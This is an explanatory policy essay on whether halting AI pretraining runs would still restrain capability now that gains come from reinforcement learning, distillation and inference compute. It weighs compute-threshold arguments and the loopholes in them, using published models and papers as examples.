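# Whether halting pretraining still matters when AI capability comes from post-training and inference

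## How a frontier model is built, and what a stop requirement would halt

A stop requirement is a legal or treaty rule that forbids an AI training run from starting or orders a run in progress to halt. Proposals for such rules became prominent in 2023 and targeted large pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. At the time, more pretraining was the main route to a more capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, says that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training (all the later training that changes the model) and from extra computing at the time of use. A rule that stops pretraining does not restrict either of these unless it is drafted to cover them.

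### The stages, followed through one model

Frontier companies publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything, so its 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 is a convenient example to follow. The model is small by current standards. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) puts the cost of training it at about $2.75 million in chip time, while a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions.

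A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the weights start out random. The training software feeds in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The Olmo team did this over 5.5 trillion tokens, which took 9.5 days on 512 H100 processors and then 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, on higher-quality data and longer documents. They use the same prediction task, so they are also part of pretraining, and the resulting model is the base model. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not sharp, however, because the team had already mixed instructions and worked reasoning into these last stages to prepare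 for post-training.

If a developer had to halt partway through pretraining, almost none of the work would be lost. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of an open model with 375 billion parameters. The software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, about every 250 steps. At some 34 million tokens a step, that is roughly every 8 billion tokens out of 15.1 trillion, so a sudden stop would lose less than a tenth of one per cent of the run. Restarting is also routine. During one unstable stretch, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and the team began the second half of pretraining from the weights alone, discarding the rest of the saved state. An order that stops such a run but leaves the files with the developer therefore pauses the work, and an order meant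 to undo the work would have to cover the checkpoints too.

The next stage for Olmo 3 is fine-tuning, which updates the weights through almost the same computation as pretraining but uses text that demonstrates the behaviour the developer wants. The team trained four versions in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, and kept the best. They then trained the model further on pairs of better and worse answers. If a regulator halted these stages, the base model would remain intact, and anyone who held it could restart them with a fraction of the hardware used for pretraining.

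In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computing therefore goes into producing text, as it does when a customer uses the model. Olmo's final RL run lasted about five days. After the release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 processors and published the result as a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think, without any new pretraining. The extension used about 12 per cent as many processor-days as the main pretraining stage (4,700 against 40,700). Halting an RL run can still leave a usable model, since the first Olmo 3 Think was in effect a checkpoint of a run that later continued, and it was good enough to release.

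RL may also be split across several runs, leaving no single run to halt. The K2 team trained five separate specialists from the same starting point, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and then merged their weights into one model. The merging took a few minutes. The team fine-tuned the model after merging, the reverse of Olmo's order. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

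The Chinese company DeepSeek combines its specialist models differently. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist goes through fine-tuning and then RL, and a single model then learns from all of them by distillation, which means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a stronger model or one that takes more computing to run (the teacher). In DeepSeek's version, the student writes the answers itself, and training moves the probabilities it gives to each token closer to those of its teachers. Only the student's weights change, so a halt would leave every teacher intact, along with the capability the developer was trying to pass on. Counting only the student's training also misses most of what went into it. A joint post by policy writers at Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI notes that the teacher's own training and the computing it uses to teach usually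 go uncounted, although they largely determine what the student can learn.

After this the weights don't change. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or copies to work with. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in which the same model becomes far more useful once it has access to external tools and databases. Building a scaffold is ordinary software engineering, and if a regulator stopped it, the model would remain and someone else could build a scaffold for it. In deployment the developer runs the finished model for its users. The processors now only make predictions, and the computing this takes is inference compute. Switching off the service leaves the weights intact. Those of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. If the developer has already published the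 weights, as both of these teams did, nobody can recall them.

### Counting a run

Regulators and researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that processors perform. A standard approximation gives the total for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

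Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the processor multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For Olmo 3, this gives 6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Many large models use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. K2-Horizon, for example, has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 24 billion for each token. The formula should use the smaller number, which gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full parameter count would overstate the run's compute by a factor of about sixteen. The formula also fits RL badly, because generating a rollout takes only the two operations per parameter per token needed for prediction, and developers may discard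 many rollouts without training on them.

### Reporting, forbidding, halting

Writers on AI policy often conflate three kinds of rule that can all use the same compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The first kind lets the developer proceed but imposes duties, such as telling the government about the run or testing the model. The laws that Toby Ord (2025) lists in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* are of this kind. The EU's AI Act puts additional requirements on models above its threshold, President Biden's executive order (since rescinded) required reports, and California's recent law uses a threshold to decide which firms must meet transparency requirements. The second kind, found in proposals for an international agreement, bans developers from starting a run above the threshold. It depends on a forecast of the run's compute, which the formula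 can supply for pretraining because the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens beforehand. The third kind orders a developer to halt a run in progress. It needs no forecast, but someone outside the company must know about the run and have the power to make the company stop.

If the threshold were exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, Olmo 3 would cross it after 5.2 trillion tokens. Under a reporting rule, the Allen Institute would file a report and train as planned. Under a ban on starting any run that would cross the threshold, it could not begin the run as designed, but it could comply by cutting the data by about 5 per cent, probably with little loss. An order to halt on crossing the threshold would come when the run was about 95 per cent complete and would leave a base model fit for every later stage.

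The extra RL that produced Olmo 3.1 ran for 21 days on 224 processors. Even if they had worked as efficiently as in pretraining, which is unlikely, the run would come to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is far below the hypothetical threshold if the run is counted separately, but if it is added to the earlier pretraining, the total is over the threshold before the RL begins. According to Epoch AI, the standard method is to add the two stages together. An official could use that total to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but would still need to determine which activity to stop.

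### Why the early proposals chose pretraining

The best-known early proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023 that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter left open how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time.

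The word "pretraining" does not appear in the letter, and "more powerful than GPT-4" describes what a system can do, regardless of which stage of training produced that ability. Read literally, it could cover a model that overtook GPT-4 through RL alone. But the signatories had size in mind. They asked for a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models" and endorsed OpenAI's earlier suggestion that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. For them, part of the pause's purpose was to shift research toward making existing systems more accurate, safe and reliable.

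In 2023 that was a reasonable division. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, by Epoch AI's figures, and more pretraining compute fairly reliably produced more capable models. Ord writes that this appealed to policymakers because they could use compute as a proxy for capability, pick out the few frontier models and spare everyone else. A large pretraining run also ties up a great many processors for weeks or months, so it was by far the easiest part of AI development to find and stop.

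### What changed with o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained by RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts that people have reproduced in the debate ever since. Both plot the model's accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, when it has a single try at each problem. Accuracy rises steadily with the compute spent on RL in one chart, and with the compute spent on reasoning during the test, with the weights fixed, in the other.

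GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model at the time, solved an average of 12 per cent of the 2024 problems (an appendix to the same post gives 9 per cent for a single attempt). With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 per cent. It solved 83 per cent when its most common answer across 64 attempts was used, and 93 per cent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. These last two gains came from inference compute alone. OpenAI found a similar effect in programming, using a version of o1 that it had trained further for programming. Under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

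Some readers have concluded more from the charts than they support. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step forward multiplies the compute, and the curves cover only one exam, in a field where a program can check the answers. A reader's comment on *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the two axes probably cover very different amounts of compute, so the charts can't be compared with each other. o1 also depended on pretraining. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, observed that the foundation of the model's training was still a fixed set of pretraining data.

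Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training for the strongest setting of o1 took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, though it is not certain that GPT-4o was the base model. If the guess is near the truth, a laboratory that obeyed a ban on new pretraining runs in early 2024 could still have produced o1, and a government watching for runs the size of GPT-4o's would not have detected the reasoning training.

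A developer can now make a model much more capable after its pretraining has ended, which raises the question of what a stop requirement should target. One answer is to keep the stop on pretraining, since every later stage needs a base model. Another is that progress now comes from later stages, so the stop must also cover post-training and perhaps inference. A third is to disregard the stage and either stop all large training runs or regulate the company that conducts them instead.

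## The case for keeping the stop on pretraining

A defender of a pretraining stop can accept that RL and inference compute now produce much of the progress. They can still argue that pretraining is the best place to intervene, because every later stage needs a base model, a big pretraining run is easy to find, a dangerous model is far harder to govern once it exists, and a rule about very large runs doesn't affect most people. The case for stopping pretraining alone borrows these arguments from writers with somewhat different aims. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using training compute to decide which models a regulator should examine, but does not propose a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a ban that covers all large training and some research.

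### Every later stage needs a base model

Reinforcement learning can work only on a model that sometimes succeeds. Extra attempts at inference help only if one of them is right, and distillation needs a teacher that was itself built on a base model. If base models can't improve, there should be some limit on what anyone can build from them, and that limit would hold even if regulators never noticed the post-training or inference work.

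Researchers measure what post-training and inference add as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without them. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate by Davidson and colleagues (2023) that techniques applied after pretraining are worth a factor of 5 to 20. For reasoning models such as o1, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a factor of 10 on certain science and mathematics tests. By Heim and Koessler's figures, pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about twenty months of growth. That gain is large, but on this view it is a single increase over a fixed base, whereas pretraining compute could have kept growing without a halt.

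Heim and Koessler expected techniques applied after pretraining to keep improving. They doubted that these would let a model "leapfrog" others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models. To allow for future improvements, they suggested a safety buffer of about a factor of ten. A government worried about models pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP would then set its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP.

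They wrote this in the summer of 2024, shortly before o1, and relied on an estimate that was a year older. A gain measured with one year's techniques is weak evidence of how large the gain could become. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, raises the possibility that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass would require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length and tries repeatedly. That would be a factor of 100, ten times the buffer. A defender of the stop can reply that the limit should then be lower, which would work for base models that nobody has trained yet but not for those that already exist.

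### A large run is easy to find and count

Much of the appeal of a pretraining stop is that training compute is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler show how to calculate it from the hardware. An A100, an older Nvidia chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if it runs for a week at its rated speed, and multiplying by the number of chips gives an upper estimate for the run. Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds and former head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, objects in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the existing rules leave too much undefined, including how to count a mixture of experts or a model that several developers train in turn. Heim and Koessler think the exact method isn't critical when compute grows fourfold a year. But for a mixture of experts like K2-Horizon, the choice of method changes the answer about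 sixteenfold, which is two years of growth. That difference would be tolerable in a reporting rule but not in a rule that decides who may train. The drafters of such a rule could settle the matter by counting only the operations that the chips actually perform.

Developers also know how much compute a run will use before it starts, as a ban on starting runs requires, but nobody knows in advance what the model will be able to do. Hooker points out that scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate compute to performance, predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text but are much less reliable for particular abilities. Programming performance is an exception and improves fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. Many of the curves are based on fewer than a hundred models. Heim and Koessler agree that forecasts of capability are unreliable, and they see this as a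 reason to use compute, since a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist.

Outsiders can also check how much compute a training run uses. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without learning anything about the model's design or data. The main threat to such checks is distributed training, in which a developer splits one run across many small clusters. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, replies that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it when there is a good chance of being caught. This is persuasive about companies but much less so about states, which might hide chips in military data centres. Barnett (2026) takes that possibility seriously in the MIRI paper *The Closing Window* and notes that both frontier companies and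 smaller groups continue to publish better methods of distributed training. Barnett adds that, for now, most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres.

Heim and Koessler also claim that compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it will get a weaker model from the same algorithm. That was a good argument when pretraining was almost the only way to use compute, but a developer can now shorten the pretraining run and use the chips for RL instead. Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pretraining would make this easier. They argue that the scaling laws describe pretraining, that small developers fine-tune models too often to keep re-measuring them, and that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent of pretraining compute and rarely more than 14. The last reason is weaker now, because the extra RL behind Olmo 3.1 alone came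 close to 14 per cent, measured in processor-days. An explanatory recital in the EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as pretraining.

The most disputed claim is that compute tracks risk. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, prediction with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy". Hooker thinks it is too crude to use alone. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. She attributes much of the progress to better data and to techniques that add little or no training compute.

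These examples are weaker evidence about compute than they seem, because they compare models by parameter count. A small model trained on a huge amount of text may have used as much compute as a large one trained on little. The examples also compare newer models with older ones, which shows that a fixed compute limit permits more capable models over time, but not that compute is uninformative about capability in any given year. Transformer similarly argued that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a fair description in 2024, though the article conceded that o1 might be the start of a change and suggested also counting RL compute, or even inference compute.

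How accurate a compute threshold must be depends on what it triggers. Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that a threshold should only be an initial filter, with tests of the model deciding what happens next. A filter that picks out a harmless model only makes the developer run some tests, whereas a ban keeps everyone from having the model. Heim and Koessler hold that crude measures should go with light, provisional requirements, so a defender of a stop can't just cite their conclusion. The defender must also argue that letting one dangerous model through is so much worse than blocking many harmless ones that a crude measure is good enough. MIRI accepts that premise because it thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but someone who mainly fears fraud or biased outputs has no reason to accept it.

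Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a moving one, which might select the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year on an index that includes test results as well as compute. This is a sensible way to choose models for an audit, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a training run may begin, because the test results come from the finished model.

### Stopping before a dangerous model exists

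Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments shouldn't delay the stop, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear and the stop has to come before a dangerous model has been trained. If a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control its use as well as further training, and controls on use are more invasive.

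According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. Inspectors need to watch large data centres to enforce a limit on training. To contain a dangerous model, they would also have to find and monitor every small cluster that could run it, and then either detect forbidden uses or verify that the chips run only approved models. If the model can do AI research, its owner could use it to find more efficient algorithms without a large training run that inspectors could notice.

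A government also could not undo the mistake by ordering the developer to delete the model. The weights are easy to copy, training leaves copies on many chips, and the developer, who has the best access, may want to keep one. Even if every copy were deleted, Barnett argues, one state might be unable to prove it to another.

This is the strongest of the four arguments, but it supports preventing a dangerous model and does not establish which stage makes the model dangerous. If a harmless base model becomes dangerous after a month of RL, a government needed to stop the RL run. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" partly addresses this problem because it includes any model that someone could modify into a directly harmful one. A base model one RL run short of danger therefore counts, and preventing it means stopping its pretraining. But the regulator must then judge, before pretraining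 starts, what anyone might later turn the model into. Barnett accepts that nobody knows a system's capabilities before it is trained, and recommends erring on the side of acting early.

It may also be late to apply the argument. Both MIRI papers would let people keep using existing models, which Barnett explicitly says are not catastrophically dangerous. Better ways of using those models could make that false. Barnett grants that governments might then need to monitor inference, but notes that if the danger only appears with very large amounts of inference compute, it may be confined to big clusters that inspectors already watch. That is a good answer for a model that needs thousands of chips per task, but it doesn't help against better scaffolding, which someone can write on a laptop. Scher and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in November 2025, describing inference scaling as an early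 sign that large training runs might matter less. They thought their agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon.

### Who bears the cost

Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for compute and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few organisations can pay that, so a limit in this range would not affect startups or most universities. Olmo 3, which used about 10²⁴ FLOP, would be well below it. Transformer argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities instead would be far harder on startups and would waste thousands of evaluations on plainly harmless models. People who only use AI would keep what they already have, which Barnett expects to make a stop cheaper and politically easier to accept.

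Users would still miss out on the better models that the stop would prevent, and Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits and losses to industry among the drawbacks of their plan. A single limit would also restrict some developers more than others. Hooker notes that a model generally needs more compute for each additional language it covers, so a limit that allows a good English model may not allow one that serves a hundred languages equally well.

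Time is a bigger problem for this argument. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Under a reporting rule, officials would review those models, whereas a ban would forbid training runs that developers could afford. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling time of 2.1 years for computing power per dollar. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years.

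A government could raise the limit to exempt small developers, but it would have to lower the limit as algorithms improve to keep blocking the same capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would then have to fall to about 4 × 10²². At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs less than $30,000, so the rule would cover a great many university departments. Scher and colleagues would avoid this by restricting the research that produces better algorithms, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. The policy would then burden researchers and no longer be just a stop on pretraining.

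### How low the limit would have to be

The view assumes that the limit set by the base model is real and that it is low enough to matter. Suppose that models become dangerous at D FLOP of pretraining when developers add nothing afterwards, and that the later stages are worth a compute-equivalent gain of g. A limit of C FLOP on pretraining then keeps models safe only if

g × C < D

If D were 10²⁷, the limit would have to be below 10²⁶ if g were 10, and below 10²⁵ if g were 100. Nobody knows either number, and both vary with the kind of danger. For example, a gain measured on mathematics exams may not carry over to designing a pathogen.

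Lowering C can always satisfy the inequality for future models, but the compute for existing ones is already spent. If a developer's largest base model used B FLOP, then g × B must also be below D, and no stop on new pretraining can change B. The view is therefore right only if today's base models are some distance from danger and g will not grow enough to close the gap. It would fail if later techniques kept improving without a ceiling, even slowly, because a long enough stop would give developers time to reach D with the models they already had. Barnett, whose plan is built around limits on training, thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well to restrain progress for more than a few months.

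## The case that a pretraining stop misses the source of progress

Critics of a pretraining stop think that post-training and inference probably add more than a modest amount to a base model, and that these gains probably won't level off soon. They argue that developers now gain more from compute used after pretraining, and that a halt would leave them every base model they have already trained. Most of these critics were writing about thresholds that trigger reporting or testing, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a stop.

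### Compute spent on answering

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguished two uses of extra inference compute. A developer can let the finished model use more compute on each answer it gives to users (inference at deployment), or can have a model reason at length and then train on the results (inference during training). Extra compute at deployment doesn't change the weights, so there is no training run to halt. Extra inference during training does lead to a training run, but that run may take place entirely after pretraining. Ord published the essay in February 2025 and a more cautious version in October.

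Ord's main example concerns deployment. Given 10,000 times as much inference compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. A limit anywhere between those two figures would allow the smaller model and forbid the larger one that it matches. The example fits research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. The February essay offers a rule of thumb:

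Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Increasing inference compute 10,000 times is an increase of four orders of magnitude. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the figure in the example. The same model would reach about 10²⁶ FLOP at the low end of the research's range and 10²⁸ at the high end.

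With current methods, the gains also often plateau after a few orders of magnitude, and more inference compute then adds nothing until researchers find a better way to use it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and that most abilities then level off. Mathematics and programming are exceptions, where 100,000 to a million times the inference compute cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. On these figures, Ord's model would stall at around the 10²⁶ level on most tasks, and would need closer to 100,000 times the inference compute to reach 10²⁷ in mathematics. Both papers rely on an estimate that Villalobos and a colleague published in 2023, so they aren't independent evidence. That estimate also predates reasoning models,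 and the plateaus may have moved since. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Few people would pay for 10,000 times the compute on every request. Ord expects people to use that much first on a few important tasks, which he finds partly reassuring. If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many copies of it, and the first systems to match a human worker may cost more than the worker. Governments might then see such systems before they transform the economy. But the expense is little protection against someone who only wants a few good answers about how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Developers can also spread inference across many sites more easily than training, which weakens Barnett's hope that a danger requiring huge amounts of inference would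 be confined to the big clusters that inspectors already watch.

Ord warned in February that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds, but in October called it a complication that "does not necessarily imply that compute thresholds should be abandoned". Models trained with a lot of compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be among them. That is a good reason to keep a reporting rule, which is meant to identify the leading models. It is a much weaker reason for a stop, which has to keep every permitted model below some absolute level of danger, whether or not a forbidden model would have been more capable. A government that accepted the example, and feared what 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining could produce, would have to set its limit below 10²⁴ FLOP.

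Regulators could try to count inference compute towards the threshold, but Ord points out that existing thresholds identify dangerous objects, whereas this one would depend on how each user runs the model. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. That would be workable for deciding which models to examine, though he concedes it would make the rule less clear-cut.

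### Compute spent inside training

A pretraining stop would prevent a developer from pretraining a new base model on better training data written by a reasoning model. Ord thinks such data might even allow pretraining to start growing again. But the stop would not prevent the developer from training the existing base model on its own best outputs, perhaps over many rounds, each much shorter than the wait for a new pretraining run. Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models. If it did, a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. The EU's AI Act counts the compute involved, but its oversight begins only when the developer puts the model on the EU market, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent the model from existing.

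Ordinary reasoning training already produces large gains for the compute it uses. The joint post by Google DeepMind's policy writers and Epoch AI argues against adding pretraining and post-training compute into a single total, because equal amounts of the two do not produce equal gains. It compares GPT-4o with o1 at its highest setting, which probably took less than 10 per cent more compute to train. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rises from 48 to 77 per cent, and the score on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, rises from 50 to 95 per cent.

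Epoch AI believes that performance would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the compute for o1's reasoning training on further pretraining instead. Epoch inferred this rather than testing it, but a calculation by Pistillo and Villalobos supports it. Using a published scaling law, they find that 14.4 per cent more training compute lowers a model's prediction error by only 2 per cent, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers could distinguish from noise. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reasoning training, because o1 also used more compute on each answer.

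The compute figures are firmer for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a base model. According to Epoch AI, the model scored 10 per cent on the 2024 AIME when RL began and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. The RL used one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining.

Returns this high may not last, because they date from a time when post-training used very little compute. Developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). They could therefore increase post-training tenfold with little effect on total compute. Compute for reasoning training then grew about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, post-training goes from 1 per cent of pretraining to the same size in under a year, and every further increase is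 expensive. xAI reportedly spent roughly as much compute on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4. Ord observes that the model does not seem to have improved much as a result, though he calls the evidence inconclusive.

### Work that the compute total leaves out

A total of pretraining and post-training compute also omits a lot of work that improves the final model. Developers increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Epoch AI reports that generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Developers also train separate reward models to score attempts during RL, and the quality of the scoring affects what the main model learns. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Tools add more capability after training. The post shows o3 doing significantly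 better with tools than without them, with no extra training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos approach the same problem as a question of legal loopholes. They describe four techniques that let a developer stay below a threshold and still end up with a more capable model:

- fine-tuning a finished model so heavily that it amounts to retraining
- reusing an earlier model to teach a new one, which can cut the compute by up to a factor of about ten
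- enlarging a trained model with fresh parameters, which saves 20 to 76 per cent
- spending more compute on inference

The estimates of the savings are rough because, as the paper acknowledges, they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. Several of those experiments also used small language models that are many years old. Nobody knows whether the savings would multiply if a developer combined the techniques. Epoch AI says researchers still don't understand well how the different uses of compute interact.

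A carefully drafted stop on pretraining could cover at least two of the four. Heavy fine-tuning on general text is the same computation as pretraining, and so is most of the training that an enlarged model needs. Reuse is harder to cover. Pistillo and Villalobos imagine a developer who trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a smaller student model that falls below the threshold. Under an enforced stop, nobody could train a new teacher of that size, but developers could keep using any teacher they had trained earlier.

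### The base models that already exist

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, or will have before any agreement takes effect. The paper concludes that governments could not prevent people from using these models, but could prevent large modifications through post-training. A stop on pretraining alone would allow those modifications. MIRI mentions two near-frontier open-weight models above 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, which are also above 10²⁴ FLOP, have come out since the mid-2025 count.

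The number of larger models is growing as well. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimated that 23 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, one fewer than Epoch AI had counted, and its median growth rates imply about 77 by the end of 2026. It also projected 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by then, up from none two years earlier. The actual counts are probably too low. Epoch AI has identified 33 models of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but only among those that developers have publicly disclosed. Where a developer gives no details, Epoch AI estimates the compute from benchmark scores, which becomes less reliable as post-training raises the scores. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cautions that Epoch AI's dataset of notable models is hand-picked and not a census.

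R1-Zero shows what a developer can make from a single existing model. Its base, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so one-fifth of that for the RL is about 6 × 10²³. MIRI says that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the RL would cost about $600,000, or rather more because RL uses chips less efficiently. If a worldwide pretraining stop had begun the day after DeepSeek released V3, the company could still have made R1-Zero, and so could anyone else with the money and skill, since the weights were public.

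How much this matters depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A pretraining halt then would still have let anyone download models about as good at hacking as the previous spring's closed models, and keep improving them for as long as the halt lasted. The companies could also have continued RL on their better, unpublished base models.

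A government might test the existing models first and permit only the harmless ones. *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a safety test run with a fixed amount of inference compute can miss abilities that appear when the model reasons for longer. The government would have to repeat its tests as people found better ways to use the models, and it could not recall an open model that later failed.

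None of this proves that developers could improve existing models indefinitely. If gains from post-training and inference do plateau, a halt on pretraining would still cap capability, though above the level of the best model on the day of the halt.

### GPT-5, and whether pretraining will grow again

OpenAI's models are the clearest sign that progress had moved away from pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to keep to that pattern.

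Epoch AI illustrates the change with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, newer reasoning techniques could match its performance by spending the same $2 million on post-training a base model that cost only $20 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. OpenAI was also short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming, and applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more post-training data than OpenAI had.

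The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, including o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If in March 2023 governments had capped training compute at three times GPT-4's, they would have blocked few of the period's leading models. This is strong evidence against a high cap, but weaker evidence against a ban on all new pretraining, which would have stopped any of these models that needed a new base model, however small.

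Larger pretraining runs may still have been working. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitted a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5, with ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as the trend predicted. On this account, pretraining still worked, and companies made smaller models because they had found cheaper improvements elsewhere.

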